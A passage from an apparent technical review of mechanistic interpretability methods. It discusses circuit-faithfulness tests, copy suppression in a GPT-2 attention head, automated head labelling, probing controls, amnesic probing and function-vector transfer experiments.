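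To test whether there is a correct procedure, Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers whose weights a compiler had generated from a known program. One of these transformers computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each letter, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so by that test the connection belongs in the circuit, but replacing its value with the one from another input changes nothing, so by that test it can be left out. Even when the program is known, the right circuit depends on whether working out the positions is part of the task.

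For the name task, zero ablation would require the circuit to include whatever determines that a name comes next. Mean ablation supplies that information, so it tests only the choice of name. A statement like "the circuit recovers 87%" is therefore incomplete without the type of ablation used.

### Statistical tests of circuits

A percentage also gives no indication of how good a score has to be. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into pass-or-fail tests:

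- Equivalence: on a random prompt, circuit and model should be about equally likely to outperform each other. The tolerance was a probability between 0.4 and 0.6.
- Independence: once the circuit is knocked out, the performance of what remains should have no statistical relation to the performance of the intact model.
- Minimality: removing any connection should do more harm than removing a connection from a random path that the researchers have added to the circuit.

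| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built by a compiler | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Variable names in Python documentation, in a small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Name task, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year ("from the year 1973 to the year 19"), in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

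The name circuit's failure on equivalence does not show a large gap in performance, because the test counts how often the circuit does better or worse, not by how much. A circuit that fell 1% short on every prompt would fail. A pass on equivalence or independence means only that the test found no discrepancy, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests would miss one.

Failing the minimality test is more informative. Removing about 20% of the name circuit's connections, or about half of the later-year circuit's, reduced faithfulness only slightly.

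They also ran easier tests against random circuits. The name circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so its score is not luck. But when the replacement activations came from a matched prompt, knocking out the circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model. This odd result did not occur with zero ablation. Knockout damage alone is therefore a poor measure of a circuit's quality.

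### Automated discovery and a common benchmark

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. Several programs now search for circuits, and they differ mainly in how they score connections. ACDC works backwards from the output, ablates each connection in turn and keeps those whose effect exceeds a threshold. Edge attribution patching applies attribution patching to connections. A refinement that uses integrated gradients takes the gradient at several points between the two runs. Mask-based methods use gradient descent to switch off as many connections as possible while preserving the model's output.

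*MIB* compares such methods under fixed conditions, which removes much of the freedom that Miller and colleagues criticised. Its tasks are the name task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions at two levels of difficulty. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, though GPT-2 small can do only the name task. Every prompt has a fixed partner that supplies the replacement activations. With m for the logit difference and ∅ for a model with everything ablated, faithfulness is

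f = (m(circuit) − m(∅)) / (m(model) − m(∅))

A method must produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections. One score, CPR, is the area under the curve of f against size, and it is higher for methods that find components which help performance. The other, CMD, is the area between the curve and 1. Its best value is 0, and it increases when a circuit performs either better or worse than the model.

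The benchmark also includes a model trained to use a known circuit for the name task. For this model, the score measures how well a method separates the circuit's connections from the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Method | CMD: names, GPT-2 small | CMD: names, Qwen-2.5 | CMD: harder science, Llama-3.1 | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
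| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not run | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| The same, with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

Integrated gradients over inputs did best overall. Methods that select whole nodes did poorly, partly because the benchmark counts every connection that leaves a node against them. Circuits found with mean ablation scored worse than those found with activations from the partner prompt, partly because the benchmark also uses partner prompts for scoring.

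*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a workshop competition that built on the benchmark, and reports that its leaderboard remains open to new methods.

Most surprisingly, exact patching came first only on GPT-2 small, even though it measures each connection's true effect while the other methods estimate it. One reason may be that the researchers ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. Another may be that it ablates connections one at a time, and their separate effects need not predict the effect of ablating thousands at once, as with backup heads.

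Neither CPR nor CMD involves removing the same parts from both the circuit and the model, so neither tests completeness. A circuit whose omissions cancel out, like the 13-head circuit, could still get a good CMD, although the omissions would have to cancel at many circuit sizes. Comparing a method's results with the known circuit checks more directly whether the method finds the right connections, and exact patching scored below chance on that comparison.

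## How much of a head's work one description covers

Wang and colleagues tested their 26 heads on one type of sentence, which makes up a tiny part of the text a language model processes. The role a head plays in those sentences may be only one of its jobs, or a by-product of some more general behaviour. To find out which, researchers have to test the head on ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues did this for L10H7, one of the two negative name movers, and concluded that a single description covers most of what it does.

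### Copy suppression

On the name task, L10H7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit, which works against the right answer. On ordinary text, it lowers the logits of words that the model is about to repeat. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. With the text "All's fair in love and", it works like this:

1. Earlier components predict a word that is already in the text, here "love".
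2. L10H7 attends from "and" back to "love".
3. L10H7 lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more probable.

In the name task, the correct answer repeats an earlier word. The name movers raise the prediction of "Mary", so L10H7 attends to "Mary" and lowers that prediction. When the team replaced what L10H7 receives from the name movers with activations from prompts with unrelated names, L10H7 attended almost equally to both names. The description also covers sequences of repeated random tokens. There, L10H7 lowers the prediction of the token an induction head would predict, and does so more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 small. Olsson and colleagues had reported heads that do this as a separate type.

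For their first evidence, McDougall and colleagues mean-ablated L10H7 on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training text, and sampled from the 5% of predictions where the head helped most. They counted a case as copy suppression if a token from earlier in the text was among the model's ten top predictions when L10H7 read the stream, among the two tokens L10H7 attended to most, and among the ten whose logits L10H7 lowered most. In the sample, 80% of cases qualified. In one, the text described Adobe users who had picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords, and L10H7 lowered the logit for "Adobe" just before "passwords". But the top 5% of predictions account for only half of the head's benefit, so these examples cannot establish what it does elsewhere.

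The team then used the weights to calculate how L10H7 would change every logit if it attended to a single token, and repeated this for every token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". On real text, when the head put more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.2% of the time.

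To test which tokens L10H7 attends to, the researchers built its query from one token's unembedding vector, as if the model were predicting only that token, and compared the query's match scores across the whole vocabulary. For 95.7% of tokens, the best match was the predicted token itself. A head that simply matched similar vectors might also pass this test, because GPT-2 small uses the same table to read tokens and to predict them. As a control, the researchers built the query from a token's input representation instead, and the match was much weaker. L10H7 therefore responds to what the model is predicting, not just to another copy of the current word.

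On real text, this account of L10H7's attention is incomplete. When the researchers kept only the part of the query that points towards the predicted word, the head's attention to that word often fell sharply. They could not identify what the rest of the query contains.

L10H7 lowers the model's average loss, the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability, but it worsens predictions for almost as many tokens as it improves. It also makes the model less overconfident, while most other heads make it more overconfident. This fits Wang and colleagues' guess that negative name movers exist to make predictions less confident, though training may have produced the head for another reason.

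### The "effect explained" measure

The weights show what L10H7 can do, but not how much of its effect on real text comes from copy suppression. To measure that, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else from the head by imposing two restrictions:

- Output: from what the head writes about each earlier token, keep only the part that lowers that token's own logit.
- Attention: keep only what the head writes about the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicts as the next word. Replace the rest with averages.

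They compared the resulting predictions with the original ones using KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Let D_restricted be the average divergence when only copy suppression remains, and D_removed the average divergence when they mean-ablate the head's whole direct effect on the output. Then

effect explained = 1 − D_restricted / D_removed

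If removing the head gave a divergence of 0.100 and restricting it to the described behavior gave 0.023, the description would explain 77% of the head's effect. The measured figure was 76.9% overall and 88.1% for the 1% of predictions that changed most when the head was removed.

The remaining 23% is the divergence that the restricted head fails to prevent. It does not mean that L10H7 does something else on 23% of texts. Some of this divergence probably comes from a broader form of copy suppression, which the restrictions partly remove. For example, after attending to "prisons", L10H7 may suppress "prison" more than "prisons". In 42% of the cases examined, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a related form of the attended word.

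The percentage also depends heavily on the test:

| Test | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Both restrictions | 76.9% |
| Output restriction only | 81.1% |
| Attention restriction only | 95.2% |
| Both, measured by the average change in loss | 82% |
| Both, measured by the average size of that change, ignoring its sign | 45% |
| Attention recomputed from the predicted word alone | 25% |
| The same, with related words and adjustments learned for each token | 61% |

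When we average changes in loss, predictions that improve cancel out predictions that get worse. The measure behind the 45% figure prevents this cancellation, so it is a stricter test of whether the description accounts for the head's effect on individual predictions.

The last two rows report tests of an assumption in the attention restriction, which keeps L10H7's real attention weights for the tokens it retains. The 95.2% therefore shows which tokens matter, but not that anyone can predict how much attention each will get. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention from the predicted word alone, with no restriction on the output, they recovered only 25% of the effect. In 39 of the 57 worst failures of the improved version, the head attended most to a capitalised word. They think their test missed cases of copy suppression, rather than that the head was doing an unrelated job.

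L10H7 scored highest with these restrictions, but many other heads in the last three layers also scored above 50%, so its 76.9% is less impressive than it would be if an ordinary head scored near zero. The evidence that copy suppression is L10H7's main function comes from the examples, the weights and the ablation together. The same analysis of attention in GPT-2 medium identified two of the three heads that act most strongly against the right name, so the behaviour is probably not unique to one model.

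### When a general description misses the role in a task

A description of a head that holds on ordinary text does not always explain what the head contributes to a task. L10H7 does the same thing on the name task as elsewhere, but Wang and colleagues found that the induction heads L5H5 and L6H9 help on that task because their output carries the position signal, not because of the token it predicts. To predict a head's role in a task, we need to know what it usually writes and which part of its output later components read.

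Even on repeated text, the induction label covers heads that behave differently. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, L5H1 and L5H5. Kissane and colleagues measured how much attention each gives to the token that induction would predict. When only one token matched, L5H5 gave the predicted token about 0.7 of its attention and L5H1 gave it less than 0.3. When two or more tokens matched, L5H1 gave it more than 0.7. They then took real passages in which at least two tokens matched and altered them so that only one did. L5H1's attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's was still 0.43. Both heads fit the definition, but L5H1 needs a longer match to attend strongly to the predicted token.

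*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) tests whether a label from one task carries over to another, in a model that processes both images and text. Earlier researchers had ranked the model's "gaze heads" by where they attended while the model described comic strips. On a new task, 23 of the 32 heads that read the next part of the image were in the top 100 of that ranking, compared with about three expected by chance. None of the 16 heads that determine the language of the answer was in the top 100. The label therefore carried over, but only to one step of the task. Ranking heads by attention alone could also make the heads for different steps harder to tell apart. When the researchers repeated the ranking on the new images, 6 of 18 heads with other roles were in the top 100, up from 3, because some of them also attend to the shape the model is about to describe.

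### Several jobs in one head

L10H7 may be unusual in having one main job. Kissane and colleagues inspected all 144 heads in GPT-2 small with sparse autoencoders. Each autoencoder feature is a direction in the combined output of a layer's 12 heads, so they could split the direction into 12 pieces, one per head, and estimate each head's share from the length of its piece. For each head, they examined the ten features in which it had the largest share. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of heads have at least two jobs.

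That figure is a rough estimate. A head's second job may not show up in ten features, and a person reading them may overlook what they have in common. For example, a head that suppresses any repeated word could have ten features about ten different words. The researchers therefore checked one head, L10H2, without the autoencoder. They tested it on copying digits, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and on completing the random-looking characters at the end of a web link. On both tasks, ablating L10H2 affected the loss more than ablating any other head in its layer. L10H2 is also one of the backup name movers, so a description based on the name task alone would leave out at least two of its uses.

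One way to look for separate jobs is to split a head's matrices into simpler parts. Singular value decomposition writes the QK matrix as a sum, so that the match score between the current position i and an earlier position j becomes, before scaling,

score = Σ_n s_n (q_n · x_i)(k_n · x_j)

Each term adds to the score if the stream at position i points along the direction q_n and the stream at position j points along k_n, and s_n sets the strength. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such terms. The OV matrix also splits into pairs of directions, one that the head reads from and one that it writes to.

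In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) used this to find out how much of each component the name task needs. They gave every direction in GPT-2 small's heads and MLPs a weight between 0 and 1, and trained the weights to preserve the model's predictions with as few directions as possible. With about 9% of the directions, accuracy on their version of the task was 0.70, compared with 0.79 for the full model.

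Ahmad and colleagues then examined the name mover L9H6. One direction responds to the first token of a text. Another responds positively to names and negatively to action words such as "went", with average values of 3.52 and −4.44. A third responds to names, often more strongly at the first mention. They describe these as separate functions, but finding names and separating them from verbs could both be parts of moving a name. They inferred the roles from what activates each direction, and they acknowledge that each direction's causal role in the model's behaviour is unsettled. In a pronoun task, however, they did intervene on single directions, and changing a direction's strength switched the model's prediction between "he" and "she".

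Directions also may not correspond one-to-one with concepts. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) argues that a head can represent a concept as a combination of several singular directions. The head could then detect more concepts than it has directions, and a label for a single direction would describe only part of a concept.

### One job across several heads

Some functions may be spread over several heads that each do other work too. Researchers call this attention superposition. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report that Anthropic's interpretability team made studying it a priority, partly because a toy model had shown it can occur. If it is common in real models, examining heads one at a time will miss some functions.

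In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for such functions by training a replacement for each attention layer. Each layer of Pythia-160M has 12 heads. Its replacement has about 6,000 much smaller units, each of which can write in only one direction, and at most 64 are active at any token. About a quarter of the units corresponded to parts of several original heads. One unit performs induction only for the word "you", and its function is split almost equally between heads L5H0 and L5H7. Other units reproduced known behaviours, including copy suppression.

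The method can also show how small units combine. For the prompt "36+62=", the replacement for Llama-3.1-8B used three units to carry the first number to the final position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 satisfies all three conditions.

He and colleagues trained the replacement to reproduce each layer's output, so these units may not be the original model's own parts, and another replacement might divide the work differently. Groups of units also share the weights that determine where they attend, so the units are not fully separate. In 24 comparisons of how well automatic descriptions fitted these units and sparse autoencoder features, the units did better in 6 and worse in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. The units are therefore about as easy to describe as those features,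 but this does not show that they are the right way to divide attention.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain attention through features instead of whole heads. If we write the stream at each position as a sum of features, each match score becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from the current position and one from the earlier position. A researcher can then ask which pair made a head attend to a word on a particular prompt, even if the head responds to different pairs elsewhere.

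Whether a whole head is the right unit therefore depends on the head and the question. A whole head is a good unit for copy suppression, where one description accounts for most of L10H7's direct effect. It is too large a unit for L10H2 and too small for induction on "you".

### Labelling every head in a model

Researchers have begun to automate the description of heads, since few will ever be studied as closely as L10H7. Some tools mainly help people choose what to study. Anthropic's HeadVis (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, May 2026) lets researchers view a head's behaviour across a wide range of text. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026), Katzy, Popescu and colleagues trained an image model on the attention maps of programming models to sort recurring patterns. The patterns predicted whether a completion would be correct with 55% to 70% accuracy,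 depending on the task. Removing selected heads raised the models' accuracy by up to 13.6%, but removing too many made it collapse. These results help identify which heads to examine more closely, but they don't explain what those heads do.

Researchers can also read a head's functions from its weights without running the model. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) describes a method that can score every head on a chosen operation or list a given head's main operations. One such operation is mapping a country to its capital, an example from the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025). The method found heads that earlier studies had identified, along with new ones. Like Wang and colleagues' copying test, however, it measures what a head could do, not whether the model uses the head that way on a given text.

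Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, gave each head several labels. They took the three strongest singular directions from the matrices of all 512 heads in Llama 3.2-1B and automatically labeled each direction based on the texts that activate it. They scored each label by how well it predicted which other texts would activate the direction. The score, F1, is 1 for perfect prediction and 0.143 for random guessing.

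In one head, L11H25, some directions received labels about holidays and seasonal events, with scores of 0.96 and 1.00, and others received labels about places. On one text, the head attended from "pumpkin" back to "Halloween", and this attention weakened when the researchers removed the pair of directions with the holiday labels. This is better evidence than the scores that the model uses those directions, because a high score shows only that a label predicts when a direction is active. Cho and colleagues warn that automatic labels can also score well on random directions. Many other directions scored zero, perhaps because their functions are too abstract for labels based on the words in a text.

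Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, wrote their descriptions as Python programs, which they could put in place of a head's attention pattern. They used AI models to write one program for each of the 1,664 heads in four models, at a total cost of about $150. Each program receives a sentence and predicts the attention weights. The researchers scored the overlap between the predicted weights P and the real weights A:

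overlap = Σ min(A, P) / Σ max(A, P)

If a head divides its attention 0.6 to 0.4 between two words and the program predicts 0.8 to 0.2, the overlap is (0.6 + 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67. The main text gives an average overlap of 69% for GPT-2 small and 74% for TinyLlama, using the best program for each head, but the appendix gives 61% and 67%. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best program was written for a different head, so many heads share a simple pattern, such as attending mainly to the first token.

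Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads with their best programs, starting with the highest overlaps. Replacing a quarter of the heads increased perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%. Programs from the wrong category increased it by more than 1,000% when they replaced only 5% to 10% of heads. But those programs could increase perplexity by sending attention to the wrong places, so deleting the heads is a fairer comparison. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deletion increased perplexity more than the best programs did at every fraction of heads tested. In TinyLlama, the two had the same effect until about a quarter of the heads were replaced or deleted, probably because the first heads replaced mostly attend to the first token and contribute little.

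Hayes and colleagues also found that programs could replace 30% to 40% of heads without a significant loss on question-answering tests, and concluded that their method almost completely captures what those heads do. The tests don't support such a strong conclusion, because deleting heads did about as little harm as replacing them, up to roughly half of GPT-2's heads or a third of TinyLlama's. The programs also replace only a head's attention pattern and keep its original OV matrix, so even a perfect replacement would not explain what the head writes.

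## Importance, readable information, repair and transfer

A researcher who writes that a head "does clock arithmetic" may have found any of four things, which Quirke separates as follows.

| Finding | Experiment | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Remove the head | The model does worse without the head |
| Decodability | Train a simple classifier on the head's output | The output contains information about the task |
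| Repair | Remove the head, then restore its original output at some positions of the same prompt | The head's contribution matters at those positions |
| Cross-prompt transfer | Move the output from a prompt that asks for one computation into a prompt that asks for another | The output carries the computation with it |

A component can be important, carry readable information and repair damage when restored, yet fail to transfer an answer between prompts. For example, a head might write the same constant vector on every prompt, which later layers need, plus a faint trace of whether the prompt contained "after" or "before", which no later component uses. Removing the head does damage because later layers lose the constant. A classifier can still distinguish "after" from "before" using the trace in the head's output. Restoring the original output repairs the damage because it brings back the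 constant. But moving the output from an "after" prompt to a "before" prompt changes only the trace, so the model's answer stays the same.

A repair test also adds less evidence beyond a necessity test than it seems to. Restoring the head's output at every position makes the run identical to the original, so full repair is guaranteed. Only partial restoration is informative, because it shows where the head's contribution matters.

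### Probes and their controls

Researchers usually test decodability with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations while the model's weights stay fixed. A probe can score well because the activations represent the property, or because the probe has enough capacity to memorise each word's label.

To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang (*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, 2019) gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one.

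| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The second probe learned arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about the model. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. In ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The higher accuracy on the first layer may only mean that individual words are easier to recognise there.

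The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents this control as a check on probes, but the random labels have to preserve any shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when patched in. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

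### Information that the model does not use

Even a selective probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with that task. Yet a probe for tense scored 82.2% on the simplest of these networks, where guessing would score 50%. The score was 82.4% when the training sentences had mixed tenses.

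Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probe's score on a network trained on the full data fell from 83.7% to 60.1%. A network can therefore contain information simply because its input did. This is especially likely in a transformer, because the residual stream keeps the input's information unless a later layer cancels it.

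To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to remove it and see how the model's behavior changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, trained another, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words.

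A probe on BERT could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common label. Deleting that information barely changed BERT's word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Deleting information about broad parts of speech lowered it from 94.1% to 61.9%, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion (0.085), though six is a small sample. BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, since the deletion took place just before the final prediction.

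Deletion can also remove too much. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. For grammatical relations, the original method made 779 deletions and cut word prediction accuracy to 8.7%, but the same number of random deletions cut it further, to 4.7%, so that experiment gave no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. A more precise method, which deletes one direction for each of the 41 kinds of relation, lowered accuracy to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% for random deletions. BERT seems to use grammatical relations, but much less than the first result suggested.

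The effect of a deletion also depends on where in the model it is made. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny transformers to close nested brackets. Probes could partly predict how deeply a bracket was nested and how far apart brackets were in the structure, but deleting from the residual stream a few of the directions the probes used barely affected accuracy. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random link. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model does not need depth or distance. But when they deleted the probes' directions from the queries and keys, the attention weight on the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. The attention step therefore seems to use those directions.

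A probe may also read a mixture of used and unused information. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B into sparse autoencoder features. Only about 12% of the probe's most heavily weighted features were also among those to which the model's choice between "True" and "False" was most sensitive. Removing 16 of these shared features flipped 13% of answers, compared with 6% for 16 that only the probe weighted heavily and 1% for random ones. The gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% when the team chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other.

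A component can also be necessary even when a probe can barely read the relevant information from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on image models that count objects. Patching the object positions in middle layers changed the count, although a linear probe could barely read the count there. In the final layer, a probe could read the count at those positions, but patching them had no effect. One explanation is that each position first supplies local information, and the full count appears there only after the model has stopped using that position.

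### Function vectors

Some internal states do carry a computation from one prompt to another. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, studied prompts that teach a task by example, such as "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", where the answer is "dirty". They extracted a vector for each task as follows:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task and average each head's output at the last token.
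2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Insert one head's average output into a run on a shuffled prompt and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Select the heads with the largest effect across many tasks. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they used 10 of the 448 heads.
5. Add up the selected heads' average outputs for the task. The sum is that task's function vector.

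They then added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model, on new prompts.

| Prompt that receives the vector | GPT-J alone | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| A single word with no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Examples with shuffled answers | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| "The word x can be understood as a synonym for" | 2.4% | 52.7% |

The first two rows average over six tasks, and the last is for the antonym vector. Todd and colleagues tested only words that the model got right when given ten proper examples, so the scores measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger. In the last row, the model produced the antonym more than half the time, even though the sentence calls for a synonym.

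The vectors also worked with 20 other prompt layouts, but their generality is limited because they carry the form of the expected answer as well as the task. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) found that function vectors for the same task were nearly orthogonal, pointing in almost unrelated directions, when one came from ordinary questions and the other from multiple-choice ones. In one test, Llama 3.1 70B was given examples of both antonyms and French translations, then the word "salty". An antonym vector from English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from French questions instead raised the probability of French antonyms, and one from multiple-choice questions mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket.

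### Transfer of single heads

Function vectors combine the outputs of several heads, which Todd and colleagues selected for the effect of moving those outputs. Quirke instead selected heads whose removal does damage, then tested whether their outputs transfer. The study covers three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral) and five kinds of computation: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties such as odd and even, dates, and clock times. Factual questions served as an extra comparison.

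For each model and task, Quirke zeroed heads at every position and looked for sets of five whose removal reduced performance on that task more than on any other. Quirke found a cleanly selective set in 13 of 18 model-task combinations, counting factual questions. Probes on the selected sets identified the kind of task with 76% to 93% accuracy, but probes on random heads from the same layers did at least as well, so decodability did not distinguish the important heads from the others.

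Restoring outputs at selected positions was more informative. In Qwen, head L23H12 had the most selective effect on arithmetic. Restoring its output at the prompt's positions repaired only 2% of the damage caused by removing it, while restoring it at the answer's positions repaired all of the damage. The head seems to help while the model is producing the answer, rather than register which operation the prompt requested. When the model wrote out its answers, removing L23H12 caused about as many errors on other tasks as on arithmetic, so the head is not specific to arithmetic by every measure.

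The clock questions in Qwen looked more promising for transfer. Removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, making it about 6.5 times less probable. The largest damage to any other task was 0.486 nats. Restoring the output of the leading head, L0H0, at the prompt's positions repaired 82% of the damage, compared with 6% at the answer's positions. This could mean that L0H0 signals whether to add or subtract hours.

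Suppose the source prompt asks for the time 3 hours after 5:00, and the target prompt asks for 3 hours before 5:00. If L0H0 carried "add", moving its output from the source to the target should shift the answer from 2:00 towards 8:00. The move raised the log-probability of the source's answer by 1.209 on prompts of this kind, and by 1.338 when both prompts asked for the same operation. The effect therefore cannot be specific to addition, although the first result alone would look like successful transfer. The move also raised the log-probability of other candidate answers, including impossible ones. The head's output seems to carry general context from the source prompt.

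Quirke used four kinds of control, each of which tests a different explanation for an apparent transfer.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Source and target ask for the same computation | The patch moves general context, not an operation |
| Source and target have the same answer but ask for different computations | The patch affects the answer itself, not the method |
| The target receives its own original activation | The patching procedure disturbs the model |
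| The target receives a random change of matched size | Any change that large would have the same effect |

If a control has about as large an effect as the real transfer, the alternative explanation it tests is still possible. Quirke also required the model's top answer to change, because a small shift in probability shows that the patch has some influence but not that the model is now doing a different computation.

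Other heads were just as easy to repair from the prompt, and none passed the transfer test.

| Model and task | Head | Repaired from the prompt | Change in the source answer's log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | L0H0 | 82% | +1.209 (same-computation control: +1.338) |
| Llama, number properties | L0H5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | L8H11 | 95% | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparison | L6H4 | 104% | −0.015 |
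| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparison | L8H1 | 95% | +0.126 (controls had similar effects) |

In Mistral, moving all five comparison heads together changed the top answer on 9.9% of prompts. Accuracy fell from 73.0% to 64.5%, but it fell further in the same-answer control, from 72.5% to 60.0%.

### What a failed transfer leaves open

These results show that necessity, decodability and repair together are not enough to infer transfer, but the models may still have a transferable representation of "add" or "subtract". The target prompt still contains the word "before", and every unpatched head can still read it. If several heads register the operation, changing one of them may not outweigh the rest, just as restoring one head fails when a behaviour needs two. The operation could also be in the MLPs, or in a combination of components that Quirke did not patch at the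 same time.

A failed transfer would be stronger evidence if the same test could detect a state known to be transferable. Quirke ran two such positive controls in Qwen. Adding a function vector to a prompt that left the task open raised success on comparison questions from 0.267 to 0.800. But when the prompt asked for the opposite comparison, success stayed at 0 with the same vector. The head transfers also required the patch to override an instruction, which is harder. Todd and colleagues' synonym prompt suggests that function vectors can sometimes do this, at least in GPT-J.

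For the second control, Quirke trained three copies of a two-layer transformer, each from a different random start, to add and subtract, keeping only the last digit. All three learned both operations perfectly, but only one formed a compact state in the residual stream that could override the requested operation. In that copy, the intervention raised the override rate from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the strongest random change of the same size. The other two copies can't be used to measure the test's sensitivity because they had no such state. Neither control moved a single head's output in a large model against an explicit instruction, so it remains unknown how often the main test would miss a real effect.

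Quirke also tested Qwen on two-step problems such as (a + b) × c. A direction in the residual stream clearly distinguished addition from subtraction in the first step, but adding it to a run produced the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials from addition to subtraction and 0 of 32 the other way. With 32 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 10.9%. For this form of problem, the intervention also had almost no effect at all in one of the two cases, which weakens that half of the result. A similar test in Llama failed its preliminary checks, so it is no evidence either way.

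Quirke ran the full set of transfer tests in only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation, with 25 questions per task and fixed wording. The confidence intervals for the head transfers are also incomplete.

### Different tests select different heads

If the four findings are separate, searching for each should turn up different heads. Induction heads and the heads behind function vectors are an example, since both have been used to explain how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads play a major part in this ability, including in large models. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two groups in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ranked heads once by how strongly each attends like an induction head on random tokens, and once by Todd and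 colleagues' patching score.

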